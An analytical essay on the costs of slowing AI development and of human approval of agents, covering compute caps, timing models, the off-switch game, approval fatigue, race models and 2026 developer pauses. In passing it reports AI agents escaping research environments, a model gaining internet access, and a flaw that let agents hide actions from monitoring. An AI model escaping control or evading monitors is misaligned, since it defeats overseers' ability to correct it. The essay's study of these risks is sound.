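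*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a tenfold cut in all the computing power a company uses for research and training would make progress about six times slower, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. At six times slower, progress that would have taken 18 months would take about nine years.

Two numbers determine the result. When computing power falls by a factor of $c$, research effort falls by a factor of $c^{\zeta}$, with $\zeta$ below 1 because research also depends on people and AI workers. The other number, $\beta$, measures how quickly software improvements become harder to find. It matters because a company with less computing power needs better software to reach the same level. On these assumptions, progress slows in the long run by a factor of

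$$N = c^{\,(\zeta+\beta)/(1+\beta)}$$

With $\zeta$ at 0.55 and $\beta$ at 1, for example, a tenfold cut makes progress about six times slower. If the difficulty of finding improvements rose extremely quickly, $N$ would approach ten.

These results depend on software research needing a lot of computing power for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a similar assumption, which it acknowledges is contestable, in a separate model where halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can do. If AI systems learned to improve software with few experiments, a cap would cause much less delay.

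The timing of the delay matters as well as its length. AI Futures expects a fixed cap to gain most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. It would rather have the time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can do more of the safety research. A rule allowing only models at least nine months old to assist AI research would provide more delay at that stage. Lawmakers can't avoid the loss to customers that delay causes, but a better rule can delay dangerous research more for the same loss.

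### What people alive today lose by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths by finding cures for disease and ageing. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The surgeon may become more skilled if the patient waits, but the patient may die in the meantime.

He counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it they would always have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then give them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

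Developers could also wait for a safer launch. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch. Let $p_0$ be the risk of catastrophe today and $r$ the rate at which research reduces it. The best time to wait is

$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if this is negative. Roughly, waiting is worthwhile while another year of research removes more risk of death than a year of ordinary life adds. The table gives some of the results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

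| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow progress in safety research isn't always a reason to wait longer. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by only a hundredth each year, launching at once is the best choice under the model, because so many people would die before the research reduced the risk much. Someone who accepts this model could therefore agree with Lifland that alignment is slow work and still oppose a long delay.

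However, these results depend heavily on a simplified death rate. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die every year, which gives them an average of 40 more years to live. The actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. With that lower rate, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of the 8 months in the table. That is an overestimate, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait would probably still be several years.

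Counting future generations can make an even bigger difference. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be worthwhile from that perspective if they reduced extinction risk. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he said he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, but thought that approach could be part of a more plausible view.

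Waiting has a downside even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, because other disasters could strike in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the risk of such disasters with the risk from AI, and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could easily be rational. Suppose other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity each year, and research reduces the AI risk by a tenth each year. Waiting then makes sense until the AI risk falls to about 1 per cent. A fall from 20 per cent to that level would take 28 years, compared with the 8 months in Bostrom's table.

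Bostrom also considers pausing only after developers have built an AGI but before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to speed up at that point because researchers can test the real system and enlist its help. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research reduces the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for another year, before progress slows again. If the risk today is 20 per cent, the best pause lasts about nine months, and if it is 50 per cent, about 16 months.

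If developers could also choose when to reach AGI, their best plan in the model would be to get there immediately in both cases and then pause for about 16 months. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He agrees with AI Futures that time near the end is the most valuable, but under his model developers should hurry now, while AI Futures wants to pause as soon as possible. The burst of safety research is an assumption, and hurrying is a bad plan if nobody pauses at the end. Bostrom thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause for 16 months without losing its lead unless its rivals paused too.

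### Adopting a new technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful new technology. In their model, each sector of the economy, such as medicine or finance, becomes more productive when it switches to the technology. But the technology may turn out to have harmful uses, and a sector that depends on it may be unable to switch back. Waiting sacrifices productivity in return for information about the danger.

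Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous and that, if it is, disasters occur at an average rate of one every two years. If $\mu$ is the initial chance and $\lambda$ is the rate, then after $t$ years without a disaster the chance that it is dangerous is

$$\mu(t) = \frac{\mu\,e^{-\lambda t}}{1-\mu+\mu\,e^{-\lambda t}}$$

The chance is about 8 per cent after two quiet years and about 3 per cent after four. As people become more confident, sectors where a failure would do more damage can adopt the technology too. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should typically start slowly and then speed up.

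They also find that faster improvement in the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Most of the benefits and damage then lie in the future, so a short wait loses a small part of the benefits and may prevent an economy from getting stuck with growing harm.

Companies adopt AI too readily if they don't pay for all the damage it causes. A tax at the same rate for every sector helps but generally isn't enough, because some sectors are more dangerous than others. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best policy may combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions on particular sectors. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that in many situations, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance.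 His argument is good when courts can measure the harm and companies can afford to pay for it, but it doesn't apply to a disaster that bankrupts the company or leaves nobody to sue it.

Gradual adoption gives up less than a general pause because low-risk sectors can go ahead while the others wait. It also protects less, since a hospital that puts off using AI is no safer from agents that escape from a developer's computers and attack the hospital's network.

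### What happens to the models people already have

A slowdown in building new models leaves existing ones in use, so people lose only the improvements that new models would have brought. Under the 70 per cent rule, customers might even get faster or cheaper service at first, because companies would have to move computing power from research to serving them. The loss would grow as the missing improvements added up.

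Bostrom also warns that a pause prolongs people's exposure to the dangers of existing models without help from more advanced AI. For example, criminals could keep using today's models to find software flaws while defenders waited for a better model to help repair them. A pause in development would not stop employers from replacing workers with the AI they already had, either. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* therefore proposes a separate tax on deploying powerful AI systems if mass unemployment becomes a concern. Unlike a cap on research, this tax would raise the price of services that people already use.

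## Whether human approval must slow capable systems down

Requiring human approval slows models already in use, whereas a slowdown in AI development delays new ones. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how often people catch mistakes the system would otherwise have made.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot designed to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. The paper proves that if she always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by asking, so it has no reason to disable its off switch. If the action could turn out either good or bad for her, asking is strictly better, because she vetoes the action only when it would be bad.

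People make mistakes, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write, for example, that it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off switch.

A simplified version of the game shows when asking pays. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise, and the person misjudges it with probability $e$. If the robot acts alone, the expected value is

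$$10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1)$$

If it asks, she lets through a share $1-e$ of the good actions and a share $e$ of the bad ones, so the expected value is

$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e)$$

Asking is better only if she is wrong less often than the robot, that is, if $e < 1-p$. The table shows the case where the robot is right 99 per cent of the time.

| | A bad action costs 10 | A bad action costs 1,000 |
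|---|---|---|
| Robot acts alone | 9.8 | −0.1 |
| Robot asks, and she is wrong 5% of the time | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Robot asks, and she is never wrong | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Asking a fallible approver is well worth the delay when a mistake loses 1,000. When a mistake loses only 10, even a perfect approver adds just 0.1, so almost any delay would make asking a net loss.

More generally, let $G$ be the gain from a good action, $L$ the loss from a bad one and $c$ the cost of waiting. Asking beats acting alone if

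$$(1-p)(1-e)L > p\,e\,G + c$$

The left side is the harm she prevents. The right side is the value of the good actions she blocks, plus the loss from waiting. As the robot improves, the left side shrinks towards zero, but the right side doesn't. With $G$ at 10, $c$ at 1 and $e$ at 5 per cent, a robot that errs once in 100 actions should ask for approval when the harm from a mistake would exceed about 157. If it errs once in 1,000, that threshold rises to about 1,600.

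*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original result to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. But someone has to know those statistics to apply the result. People usually want to approve a system's actions because they doubt its error rate, or doubt that it is trying to do what is best for them. The game leaves out the second doubt because the robot is assumed to have that aim.

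A developer could make a robot ask for approval more often by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this reduces the value the robot produces, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. The loss looks inherent, since the robot is ignoring information it has.

### Whether people improve on the machine's decisions

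The game implies that adding a person helps when the person judges better than the machine and hurts when the machine judges better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found this pattern across more than 100 experiments. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone, and where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone. On average, combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two.

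Most of that work used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone, so better AI has not solved the problem.

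The benchmark is strict because researchers learn which partner was better only after the experiment, and picking the higher score each time favours whichever partner got lucky. The AI agents may also have made undetected errors, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

A bigger limitation is that these experiments cover many ways of working together, not just approval, and they measure average performance. An approver who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if she prevents one disaster, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

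### When reviewers can't keep up

Approval takes time even when the reviewer is available. Vorwerck (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once programming agents work for hours or several run at once.

The delay can grow suddenly. Suppose an approval takes one minute on average. Under the standard assumptions about requests that arrive at random, the average time from request to answer is

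$$\frac{1 \text{ minute}}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the reviewer's time that requests take up. It is two minutes if she is busy half the time, ten minutes at 90 per cent and 100 minutes at 99 per cent. If the agents then become a little faster, the queue grows without limit. The company has to hire more reviewers, slow the agents down or review less.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that faced this choice. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

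| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. On these figures, reviews with a written comment increased by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while pull requests that no person reviewed increased about ninefold.

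AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than others by the same author in the same month. But the company mostly avoided delay by giving up part of the protection. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They can't rule out hidden defects, and they studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and may not be typical.

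Open-source projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organizations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The median gap in review rates between these and AI-assisted pull requests was about 8 percentage points, but it disappeared after adjustment for contributor, so it may partly reflect individual habits. For contributors classed as operating fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI received no explicit review before they were closed.

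AI-written code may take people longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review. He et al. found no such increase at their company.

### How closely people read approval requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users before running commands or changing files. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

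Many users stop answering approval requests altogether. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* summarizes the results of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions. New users had Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

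A careful person would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 per cent of the testers blocked it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

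In the example where a bad action loses 1,000, an approver who caught 13.6 per cent of bad actions would raise the expected value from −0.1 to only about 1.3, even if she never blocked a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake, which would make approval most reliable when the stakes are highest. But these testers missed commands that would have been very damaging in real life.

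But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. In a randomized experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people were more vigilant. When asked about each action, they stopped about 60 per cent of those that overreached. Each person saw seven such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. People probably pay more attention when problems are common. If so, approval gets less reliable as systems improve, because mistakes become rarer.

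Some of the failure comes from how software presents the choice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31 the request displayed a command without making clear what it would do to their files. Better software could list the files a command will delete. This problem is not inherent to human approval, and reducing it would still leave the decision with the person.

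### Asking only about grave or irreversible actions

The off-switch calculation suggests that an agent should ask for approval only when a mistake would do great harm. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them irreversible. If each approval takes a minute, approving every action would take nearly 17 hours, while approving only the irreversible ones would take ten minutes. People can inspect the results of the other 990 later and undo what they don't like. This still takes their time, but the agent doesn't have to wait.

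The testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of requests won't by itself make people good reviewers, although it might also help them pay more attention to each one.

Something has to decide which actions are grave. In August Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a model "reviews actions instead of you", according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

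Users who adopted auto mode on team and enterprise plans completed about 25 per cent more pull requests. They chose to adopt it, so the difference may partly reflect who they are, but it gives some idea of how much constant approval slows work. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, reports hearing from Anthropic staff that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

People then review only the actions that the software passes on to them, so if it misses a dangerous action, nobody sees it in time. Anthropic reports that among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was less common with auto mode (2.4 per cent) than with manual approval (6.3 per cent). This suggests that people give up little protection, though users may choose manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to critical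 systems themselves.

People could keep control over which actions need their approval by writing rules in advance, for example requiring it for any payment over $10,000. In the randomized experiment's initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who were asked to approve each action. Experts may write better rules, but only for dangers they have thought of.

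Selective approval helps least when an action is both serious and urgent. Suppose an agent defending a hospital's network finds an intruder and proposes disconnecting the patient records system. A wrong decision could endanger patients, so a person should approve it, but every minute of waiting gives the intruder more time. The hospital could keep someone on duty all night to answer within a minute, but the intruder would still have the time that person needs to think, whatever technique the hospital used.

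### Approving plans instead of steps

A person can also approve a plan once and let the agent carry it out. If a plan has 50 steps that would each take a minute to approve, and the whole plan takes five minutes to read, she spends five minutes instead of 50 and the agent waits only once.

People seem to take plans more seriously than single commands. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with 3 per cent of requests to approve an action. Users probably reject many of those plans because they want something done differently, not because the plan is dangerous, but the rejections do show that users are reading them.

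This also divides the work sensibly, with people choosing the aim and the agent working out the details. *AutoAnalysis* found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the division caused the improvement.

Humans still check what the agent is trying to do, but not how it does it. A plan to "remove old files" might look harmless to someone who doesn't know that one of them is the only copy of a patient database. An automated check would have to watch for steps that depart from the plan or have effects that aren't in it. Plans will also become harder to approve as agents take on longer projects. A plan for a month of work must either be very long or leave most decisions to the agent, and some decisions will depend on things nobody knows at the start.

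One compromise is for the agent to ask for approval only at major decisions. The total wait then depends on how many decisions people want to make, not on how many actions the agent takes. The wait is inherent for choices that people want to make themselves, such as which patients a hospital should treat first.

### AI help for reviewers

AI can read a long change to a program, summarize it and point out the risky parts. A reviewer who needs ten minutes instead of an hour can handle six times as many changes. *AutoAnalysis* found that AI improved people's performance more when it explained its output. With this kind of help, human judgement remains the check as long as the reviewer can verify the points that matter, for example by reading the lines the AI flagged.

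AI reviewers meant to help human reviewers can end up replacing them. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated reviews became common while human reviews became rarer and less thorough. If a person approves whatever the AI reviewer recommends, requiring their approval slows the system down without making it safer.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems may share blind spots. Two independent checks that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions will together miss 1 per cent, but if both miss the same actions, they will still miss 10 per cent.

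People can also miss the same dangers as an AI check. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, we would expect them to catch about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to catch. Requiring both approvals would have interrupted everybody and raised the share blocked from 89.0 to only 89.6 per cent. A more attentive expert might have raised it much further.

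### Where future reviewers will come from

Catalini and colleagues argue that human verification is becoming the scarce resource in an economy with capable AI. In their economic model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but human time and attention limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. They point out that people first adopted AI for things they could check in seconds, such as images and short pieces of code. Longer and more consequential tasks are harder to check, so companies have a growing incentive to use results that nobody has verified.

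This seems right about the direction, and the review figures above are consistent with it. But the delay per task need not stay long, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding it, and one human decision can cover increasingly large pieces of work. The firm limit is the number of decisions people can examine carefully, and it matters less if most actions are reversible.

The supply of good reviewers could also shrink. People usually learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it first. Catalini and colleagues argue that if AI takes over junior jobs, fewer people will gain the experience they need to check AI later. A company that wants human approval to remain meaningful in ten years may therefore have to pay beginners to do work that AI could do faster today. Simulated practice could make the training cheaper, as Catalini and colleagues suggest, but people will still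 need time to learn.

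## What a remaining cost means for a strategy of making safety cheap

A company that trains human reviewers for the next decade has to compete with companies that don't. One strategy for AI safety would remove such disadvantages by making safe AI as cheap and useful as unsafe AI, so that every developer would choose it out of self-interest. The strategy wouldn't require treaties, laws or trust between rivals, so it would work even in countries that refuse to cooperate. Partial success would help too, since people accept a rule more readily when it costs less to follow.

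If some protections have a minimum cost that research can't reduce, research alone can't complete the strategy of making safety cheap. How much that matters depends on how much cost developers are willing to accept and how much damage those who refuse can do.

### Five developers and a floor of 8 per cent

Suppose a protection reduces an AI system's value by 28 per cent. Better techniques could remove 20 points of this loss, but the other 8 are inherent. Five developers of equal size would accept losses of at most 2, 5, 9, 15 and 30 per cent. At first, only the developer with the 30 per cent limit adopts the protection. Once research has removed the 20 points, the developers with limits of 9 and 15 per cent adopt it too. The other two never do, because their limits are below 8 per cent.

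In the table, the protection works perfectly, and each developer without it independently has either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Cost of the protection | Developers without it | Overall risk at 10% each | Overall risk at 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 4 | 34% | 99.99% |
| 8% | 2 | 19% | 99% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If harm grows in proportion to the number of unprotected developers, research halves the harm. If each unprotected developer has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, research nearly halves the risk of one. But if a single unprotected developer is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, removing the first 20 points of cost achieves very little, and the outcome depends on the last six.

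A careless developer does less damage if it is far behind the others, or if they can defend themselves. Amodei argues that well-built AI will be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built AI. If he is right, three careful developers out of five may be enough. This is more plausible for attacks on software, which defenders can repair quickly, than for an engineered disease.

In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, where a developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, adoption wouldn't spread by itself even after most developers had joined. The last developer to adopt a protection would lose almost as much as the first. In a five-way race, a protection that cuts performance by 8 per cent lowers a developer's chance of winning by about 6.5 per cent if no rival has adopted it, and by about 6.4 per cent if every rival has.

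### Trading safety for speed

Developers can also adopt part of a protection. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed.

Each of $n$ teams has a skill, which is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

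Suppose that no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it would have won one time in $n$ anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely, so it loses $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

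$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this is more than 1. The chance of disaster is $1-s$.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the results when each team knows only its own skill and when every team knows everyone's. With $\mu$ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
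| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk because losing to a rival hurts more. Extra teams usually raise it too, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own project more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take the risk, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

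More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues don't vary how much safety lowers a team's score, but their formulas make it easy to do so. If each unit of safety takes $\kappa$ off the score instead of 1, this has the same effect as dividing $\mu$ by $\kappa$. If research cut $\kappa$ to a fifth of its value for five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster would fall from 80 per cent to zero when nobody's skill is known, from 83 to 17 per cent when teams know their own, and from 83 to 39 per cent when they know everyone's.

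So in some cases every team will choose full safety even if it still has a cost. But real developers are closest to the last case, because they sell their models and publish test scores. In that case, some risk remains as long as safety has any cost.

The finding about information complicates the case for more openness among developers. *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's rival proposal to Amodei's, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and will publish its own progress on this measure despite the commercial sensitivity. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, publishing such figures would make the race more dangerous. But the teams in that model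 can't make agreements, and developers who want to keep to a shared limit have to know how capable one another's systems are.

### When a worse disaster deters nobody

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that even a terrible risk would not make every developer hold back if a catastrophe hurt all of them equally, though many people expect it would. Tan studies two players in a race that is already under way, in which the winner takes nearly everything.

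A much simplified version shows the reasoning. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs each player 1,000, whichever of them deploys first. The player who deploys first can expect

$$0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 1000 = -230$$

and the one who waits can expect −300. Deploying first is better, although both players would be better off if neither deployed. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, both figures would fall by the same amount and the choice wouldn't change. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

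The argument depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the rival instead deploys with probability $r$ when the other player waits, waiting is worth $-300r$, which is better than −230 if $r$ is below about 77 per cent. With a catastrophe ten times worse, waiting is better if $r$ is below about 98 per cent, so the size of the catastrophe matters when the rival might not deploy. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both players can keep to safe development if the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of moving first. Their players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given.

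A developer's decision to wait therefore depends heavily on what it believes about its rivals. A developer that is sure its rivals will never stop has no reason to wait, and it gives them the same excuse when it goes ahead. Evidence that a rival is willing to wait could change the decision even if the technology and the danger stayed the same.

Tan's assumption that second place is worth almost nothing is also doubtful in today's market, where several developers earn large revenues. It is more plausible if the first very capable system gives its owner military dominance.

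Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the prize for winning stays the same. In 2026, companies did slow some of their work after AI agents escaped their control, which is a partial test of this prediction.

### What developers have paid

The table lists the main voluntary delays by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 for which somebody has reported the length or the cost.

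| Step | Length | Stated reason | Known cost | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | Its ability to attack software | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Over |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got onto the internet | A "real competitive cost", with no figure | Over since 1 October |
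| Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and safeguards | No figure | Continuing until January or later |
| Anthropic waits before using a new model to improve its successors | 14 days per model | Slower self-improvement | No figure | Company policy, as an experiment |

OpenAI paused training because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and tightened its network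 restrictions before resuming training.

Some of the benefit went to other people, since the agents discovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. METR and Redwood Research separately reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs.

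In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says that no safety or security incident led Anthropic to postpone its training run. He says the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

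Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article critical of Anthropic, points out that the company is the only source for both the original training date and the new one. The article notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading in November. It also says nobody has explained who checks the 14-day wait, which exempts safety work and lets the company decide what qualifies.

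There is better evidence that the delay itself was real. Anthropic had disclosed it to investors in October, in a filing where a false statement would carry legal risk, and the newsletter's author accepts that the company probably postponed something. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors and reduce its revenue. Anthropic's shares rose by 7 or 8 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay publicly, but funds that track certain indexes had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

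### Willingness to pay, or a response to incidents

A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has selfish reasons to pause. It risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so a short pause may save it money. In that case the pause has no safety cost, in the sense of a payoff given up, because the company would have chosen it for commercial reasons anyway. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September probably reflected both self-interest and a real willingness to give up profit for safety, and nobody outside the company can separate the two.

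No single incident forced the November delay, but incidents helped persuade Amodei, who ordered it. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted Anthropic had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less serious, caused partly by broken training environments that its filters had missed. The attack on Hugging Face was also one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown.

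Holding back Mythos is better evidence of willingness, because it began months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. That is a large loss in a close race, though the estimate comes from Amodei, who made the decision.

The other known sacrifices look small by comparison. Eleven days is 3 per cent of a year, and Lifland estimates that the postponed training run delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days. These figures are minimums for what the companies would accept, since they might have given up more if they had thought it necessary. But the figures don't show that any developer would accept a permanent loss of 8 per cent.

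Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a real short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why the company would notice this in time and then act on it.

Larger promises have usually depended on rivals. In June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, but said the leading developers would all have to take part and be able to prove it, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since one of the leading developers would always refuse. Infobae observed that in September the company committed to being inspected but not to slowing down alone. The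 November steps went further because Anthropic slowed some of its work without waiting for others, although it alone decides when the training delay ends.

OpenAI has a similar worry about acting alone. According to NDTV Profit, it complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Developers who think this way might give up more for safety if they could see that others were doing the same, which is a good reason to let outsiders inspect all of them. But inspection has limits. According to Tech Trenches, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast with AI help, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

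### Where to spend the effort

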